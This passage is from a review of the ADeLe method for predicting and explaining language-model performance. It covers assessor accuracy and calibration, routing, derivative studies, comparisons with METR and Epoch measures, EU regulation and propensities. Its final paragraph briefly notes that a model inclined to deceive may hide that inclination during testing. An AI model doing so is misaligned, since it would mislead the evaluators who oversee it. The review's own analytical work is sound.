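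Zhou and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.74, 0.76 and 0.74 for r = 0, 0.25 and 1, with calibration errors of 0.21, 0.11 and 0.14. The formula is far easier to understand than a forest, and it needs no training once the abilities are known. But its best AUROC is well below the forest's 0.84 on new instances, and only slightly above the 0.73 of a single difficulty score. The supplement gives no separate results for held-out tasks or benchmarks.

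Taken literally, the geometric mean formula would also predict certain failure on every open-ended question with an unguessability of 100, because such a question has a guessing term of 0 and a geometric mean that includes a 0 is itself 0. This may be one reason why the formula is so badly calibrated for strong models.

### Does one missing ability explain a failure?

In the paper's toy case, the authors put the model's predicted failure down to its second ability. Leaving out the guessing term, the formula gives these values:

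| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The lowest value is 0.12, which agrees with the authors' prediction of failure. But the geometric mean is 0.52, the mean at r = 0.25 is 0.57 and the ordinary average is 0.67. The team tested these three settings, and under all of them success is more likely than failure, even though the example is meant to show how one weakness causes a failure.

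The shortfall counts for even less when there are more scales. If a model exceeds 17 demands by two levels and falls two levels short on the eighteenth, the geometric mean is 0.79. Multiplying the probabilities would make every weakness count, but the predictions would be too low. A model that exceeded all 18 demands by two levels would have only a 10% chance of success.

The explanation might still hold with a different formula. The published version gives every scale the same gentle slope, although the team had fitted a separate slope for each. With a slope three times as steep, the geometric mean in the toy case falls to 0.22, and failure is again the natural prediction. AUROC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so a formula that gives the toy instance 0.57 could still rank it correctly below most others. The results do show that the best-performing version of the formula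 lets strengths offset weaknesses, which the toy explanation assumes they can't do.

Zhou and colleagues go further and say their method allows "causal" explanation. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change one demand while keeping the others fixed and see whether the model's success changed as expected. For example, if a model fails a medical question for lack of knowledge, it should do much better when given the relevant textbook passage. If it still fails, lack of knowledge was probably not the cause, or at least not the only one.

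The paper reports no test of this kind. Its evidence consists of patterns across existing questions, in which many demands rise and fall together. Conceptualisation, for instance, has correlations above 0.8 with two other scales, so it is hard to tell which of the three is responsible when a model fails. Among questions where spatio-physical reasoning is the highest demand, Zhou and colleagues did not find the expected drop in success at higher levels, which they attribute to a shortage of suitable questions. For now, an ability profile is better seen as a source of hypotheses about why a model failed, which further experiments could check.

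### Choosing a model and refusing risky questions

The authors propose two practical uses for the predictions. One is routing each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to the cheapest one that is likely enough to. The 18 scales could be more valuable for routing than their small lead in AUROC suggests. A high difficulty score may lower the prediction for every available model, while a demand profile can show that the question is mostly about law, which favors a model that is particularly good at law.

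Good predictions for each model don't guarantee good routing. *SkillEval* (2026), which tests routing by skill profiles, reports that a rival method, IRTNet, predicted individual answers more accurately but chose a correct model less often. Routing depends only on which model ranks first for a given question, so accurate predictions about the others may not help. Zhou and colleagues suggest routing as an application but don't test it. The ratings also take time and money, which could cancel the savings from sending easy questions to a cheap model.

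The other use is to refuse a question, or pass it to a person, when the predicted chance of success is too low. Asking the model to predict its own success is a poor substitute. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from three families estimated their chances on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. A model's internal activity may still contain information about whether it will succeed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a simple linear method to predict success on mathematics and coding problems from this activity before the model writes anything. That method requires access to the model's internals, while demand ratings also work for models available only through an online service.

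Calibration matters more than ranking when deciding whether to refuse an answer. A hospital that accepts answers only when the predicted chance that they are correct is at least 95% needs that figure to be right for its own questions. The ratings' average error on held-out benchmarks is low, at 0.04, but this covers many kinds of question, and the error for GPT-4o is 0.06. An organisation would need to check the predictions on its own material before relying on a threshold like this.

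No assessor could predict every result, because some of the variation is close to random. A model may guess correctly, reproduce a memorized answer to a question that looks hard, or respond differently to two wordings that have the same ratings. Even an assessor that gave the exact chance of success on every question would have an AUROC of only 0.83 if those chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

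Grading also adds errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct, but the answer key can be wrong too. GPT-4o failed a question about which post the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after serving as foreign minister. The answer printed in the supplement is European commissioner, although Kallas was finance minister and then prime minister in between.

The authors argue that because of such noise, their results understate how well the ratings can predict. That is probably true, but the same noise also lowers the rival assessors' results. It also cannot explain the fall from 0.84 to 0.75, since all three tests use the same questions, answers and grades.

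## How the proposal was received and how it compares with other measures

Most of the public praise for ADeLe comes from its authors and their institutions. Few independent experts have commented on it in detail, so the better outside evidence comes from people who have used the ratings or ability scores in their own work.

### "88% accuracy"

When the *Nature* article appeared, Microsoft reported that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. Microsoft had given the same figure in an earlier post about the preprint, *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. In the press release posted on AlphaGalileo, Martínez-Plumed cited "around 90% accuracy".

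The number almost certainly comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which measures how well the assessor ranks questions and is not an accuracy. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct, and it depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, someone who predicts success every time is 95% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. If the model instead gets half the questions right, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures form two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.88 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% at best.

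The 0.88 also covers only new questions from familiar tasks. The announcements were about unfamiliar tasks, where GPT-4o's figure is 0.85. A company would probably get fewer than nine correct forecasts out of ten on its own new tasks.

Cambridge Judge Business School announced that the study had resolved the debate about whether AI can reason. That claim goes too far, since the debate is partly about what counts as reasoning. One of the paper's co-authors was more restrained in a post recommending the method to AI safety researchers. The co-author called the AUROC gain over the fine-tuned Llama modest and emphasized the better calibration more. For people who cared only about accuracy, the co-author suggested combining the ratings with a language model that reads the question.

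One outsider, who writes an annual survey of AI safety research, described ADeLe as a favorite among new evaluation methods and one of the three measures of AI progress that deserve the least distrust. Zhou had run tests for the survey without charge, so this praise isn't fully independent. The writer also advised against taking any such measure too seriously, since developers are under strong pressure to score well.

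### Using the ratings to shorten tests

Running a model on a large benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so developers want to estimate the full score from a small sample of questions. In *Scales++* (2025), Bean, Seedat and colleagues used the demand ratings to choose that sample. They work at Thomson Reuters and the University of Oxford and did not work on the original paper.

GPT-4o rates every question on 16 of the scales. An algorithm then groups questions with similar ratings, and the model under test answers one question from each group. One estimate weights each answer by the size of its group. A second uses how the model's success changes with the demand levels, and the final score combines the two.

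Rival methods choose questions based on how about 300 earlier models answered all of them. Scales++ uses 16 ratings per question instead of those 300 answers, which is why the paper claims it cuts the upfront work more than 18-fold. Scales++ can also be used on a new benchmark that no model has taken yet.

Bean and colleagues tested the method on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with 28,659 questions. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The rival method is the better of two that use item response theory to make the estimate.

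| Share of questions | Number | Random sample | Rival method | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 72 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 143 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 287 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 573 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Scales++ clearly beats random sampling only with the smallest sample. Picking 143 questions at random works better than using Scales++ to pick 72, and requires no ratings. The ratings take about 459,000 calls to GPT-4o. If every call costs the same, the ratings become cheaper than running the full benchmark only after 17 models or versions of a model have been tested. A "Lite" version largely avoids this expense by training a small network to imitate GPT-4o's ratings. It rates the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes, with similar errors.

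The method did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely hard academic questions. With 1% of the questions, its average error for six recent models was 3.5 points, against 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points. Many of these questions are too hard for GPT-4o, which suggests a model can usefully rate questions it can't answer. This matters for ADeLe because its battery needs harder questions, which will also have to be rated.

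### Progress over time

A policy research group, also independent of the original team, used the ability scores to study how fast AI is improving. By then the ADeLe team and its collaborators had increased the number of profiles from 15 to 21. The group combined the 18 scales into ten and plotted each model's scores against its release date. It fitted a straight line to the scores of the models that had equalled or beaten every earlier model.

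The lines fit well on every scale except attention, with no sign of a plateau. On the volume scale, each level stands for roughly ten times as much human working time as the one below, so steady gains in level mean exponential growth in the length of the tasks. The analysts note that this agrees with the trend found by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

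They also added a human reference point from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for school students. Using 183 questions for 13-to-14-year-olds, they defined a hypothetical student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right and fails all the others. They then calculated this student's abilities in much the same way as a model's. The comparison was possible on seven of the ten scales, and the best models overtook the student on all seven in 2023 or 2024.

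The invented student is only a rough stand-in for someone in the top fifth of the class, since real students miss some easy questions and solve some hard ones. The analysts also note that the tests use only text and allow no tools, that the 21 models include no version of Claude, and that the battery has no questions rated above 5, although the best models now score above 5 on every scale. The most recent part of each trend is therefore extrapolated and is weak evidence about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The annual survey's writer also plotted ADeLe scores over time, but saw growth that had been faster than exponential and then slowed, perhaps to a straight line.

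### Anchoring the levels in human results

Each higher level is meant to make success ten times rarer among people. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to check this against real test results. They collected questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is known, drawing on five sources that include TIMSS and ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests.

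Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so the team asked a language model to estimate the worldwide success rate on each question. They told the model who had taken the test and how many had got the question right. The estimate was supposed to allow for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school. The team then calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level.

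The factor was far from ten on many scales. With each level, success becomes about 32 times rarer for volume and 17 times rarer for attention, but only 5 times rarer for knowledge. Romero and colleagues regard the knowledge scales as well calibrated, yet over five levels a factor of 5.1 makes success about 3,500 times rarer, while a factor of ten would make it 100,000 times rarer. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the factor is close to 1, so questions with higher ratings are hardly any harder for people. If these figures are right, a 4 on one scale can't be compared with a 4 on another.

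However, the figures depend on the accuracy of the language model's estimates. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates had an average error of 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for the subgroup's own results. On TIMSS, the estimates did worse than the unadjusted subgroup results. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup results.

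Even success on this test would not show that the method works for the whole world population. Each subgroup was part of the group whose results the models had to estimate, and extrapolating from a class of 14-year-olds to all living adults is a much bigger step. The policy analysts used TIMSS data that Romero had shared with them but left out the worldwide estimates, which they considered too fragile for now. They didn't cite the TIMSS errors as their reason, but those errors support the decision.

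### Choosing between measures

Several other groups have proposed ways to summarise what AI can do. The ADeLe team criticises most of them in its post urging researchers to adopt its own method. The team is a competitor, and in its objections it largely assumes that a good measure should explain and predict individual successes and failures, whereas most of the rival measures were built for other purposes.

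METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds 50% of the time. In its 2025 paper, METR reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months. The measure is easy to understand, has no upper limit, and suits someone who wants to know how much work they could give an agent. It also uses measured human working times, whereas ADeLe's volume ratings are a language model's estimates.

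The ADeLe team calls the measure simplistic because it uses one dimension, and argues that adding others greatly improves predictions. The team's ratings predict better than a single difficulty score, but that score was only GPT-4o's estimate. The team hasn't compared its ratings with measured working times on METR's tasks, where time might predict much better.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so it can use published scores to compare models that took different tests. It is more practical than ADeLe for ranking many models or following overall progress, because ADeLe needs a model's answers to thousands of individual questions.

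The ADeLe team objects that the index also has only one dimension and that its scores can shift when new models or benchmarks are added. It notes that Anthropic discusses the same problem in the system card (a safety and testing report) for its model Mythos. The shifts matter more to someone who wants a fixed threshold, such as a regulator, than to someone comparing models in the same edition of the index.

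In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues divide human intelligence into ten broad abilities, following a leading theory in psychology, and score a model on each. The total measures how close the model is to artificial general intelligence, which they define by comparison with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%. The list includes vision, hearing and long-term memory, all of which ADeLe leaves out, so it better shows what a text-based test might miss. The ADeLe team replies that the categories have no common scales of difficulty and therefore can't predict much. A single percentage can also hide large differences between a model's abilities, as any average can.

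The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its own indicators of AI capability in June 2025. Experts decide which level AI has reached in areas including language and robotics. Policymakers can understand the results without knowing about benchmarks, and the experts can consider abilities for which no good test exists. The ADeLe team would prefer levels based on test results, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and could complement its own.

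In discussing the OECD, the team also concedes that the initial list of abilities matters less than one might think, as long as researchers check which ones help predict results. This weakens the case for ADeLe's particular 18 scales but strengthens the case for its general method, which could also test someone else's list.

### Versions, agents and regulation

In May 2026 the project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still listed only version 1.0 of the battery, with an invitation for other researchers to add benchmarks, levels and dimensions. More models have been tested, and Microsoft's post on the *Nature* article mentions results for GPT-5. These accounts describe versions for images, robots and agents that carry out long tasks only as proposals, along with the extension of the scales beyond level 5. In its call for adoption, the team names no AI company, evaluator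 or regulator that has made the method part of its routine testing.

The most concrete proposal for official use comes from *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that Martínez-Plumed co-wrote with three others. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The Act gives a billion parameters as one sign of this, but size is an indirect measure of what a model can do.

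Burden and colleagues propose using ADeLe to measure four abilities instead: attention, comprehension and expression, abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator would combine the four scores and compare the result with a threshold. They leave the formula and the threshold open, and these choices could decide whether a model falls under the law. A model with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3.25, a geometric mean of 2.83 and a harmonic mean of 2.29. With a threshold of 3, it would count as general-purpose only if the regulator used the ordinary average. Burden and colleagues state that their study does not represent the Commission's position.

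### From abilities to tendencies

A capable model may still fail because it is too cautious, too confident or biased. The team had planned to extend its method to such tendencies, which it calls propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) present a first version in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, based on the observation that more ability never hurts, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak.

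Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, so the right answer requires a tendency within a certain band. If θ is the strength of the model's tendency, and *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, the chance of success is proportional to

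σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before and a controls its steepness. The first factor is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adjust the formula so that the chance is 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at either end. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula turns into the ordinary one for abilities.

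They wrote rubrics for risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They then instructed 12 models to show each tendency to different degrees and estimated its strength from about 250 simple questions per tendency. In most cases, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more. GPT-4o was an exception on extraversion, with a correlation of 0.60.

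Adding ratings for three of the tendencies to the 18 ability ratings improved predictions only slightly. On six benchmarks from the ADeLe battery, the AUROC rose by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the assessor, with gains for 10 of 12 models. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. All six benchmarks were ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, where these tendencies probably matter little.

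Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more when models act as agents over long periods or deal with people, but they leave those settings for later work. The co-author who recommended ADeLe to safety researchers also hoped to measure deception and the pursuit of goals. These would be harder to study than a preference for red, because a model inclined to deceive may hide that inclination during a test.
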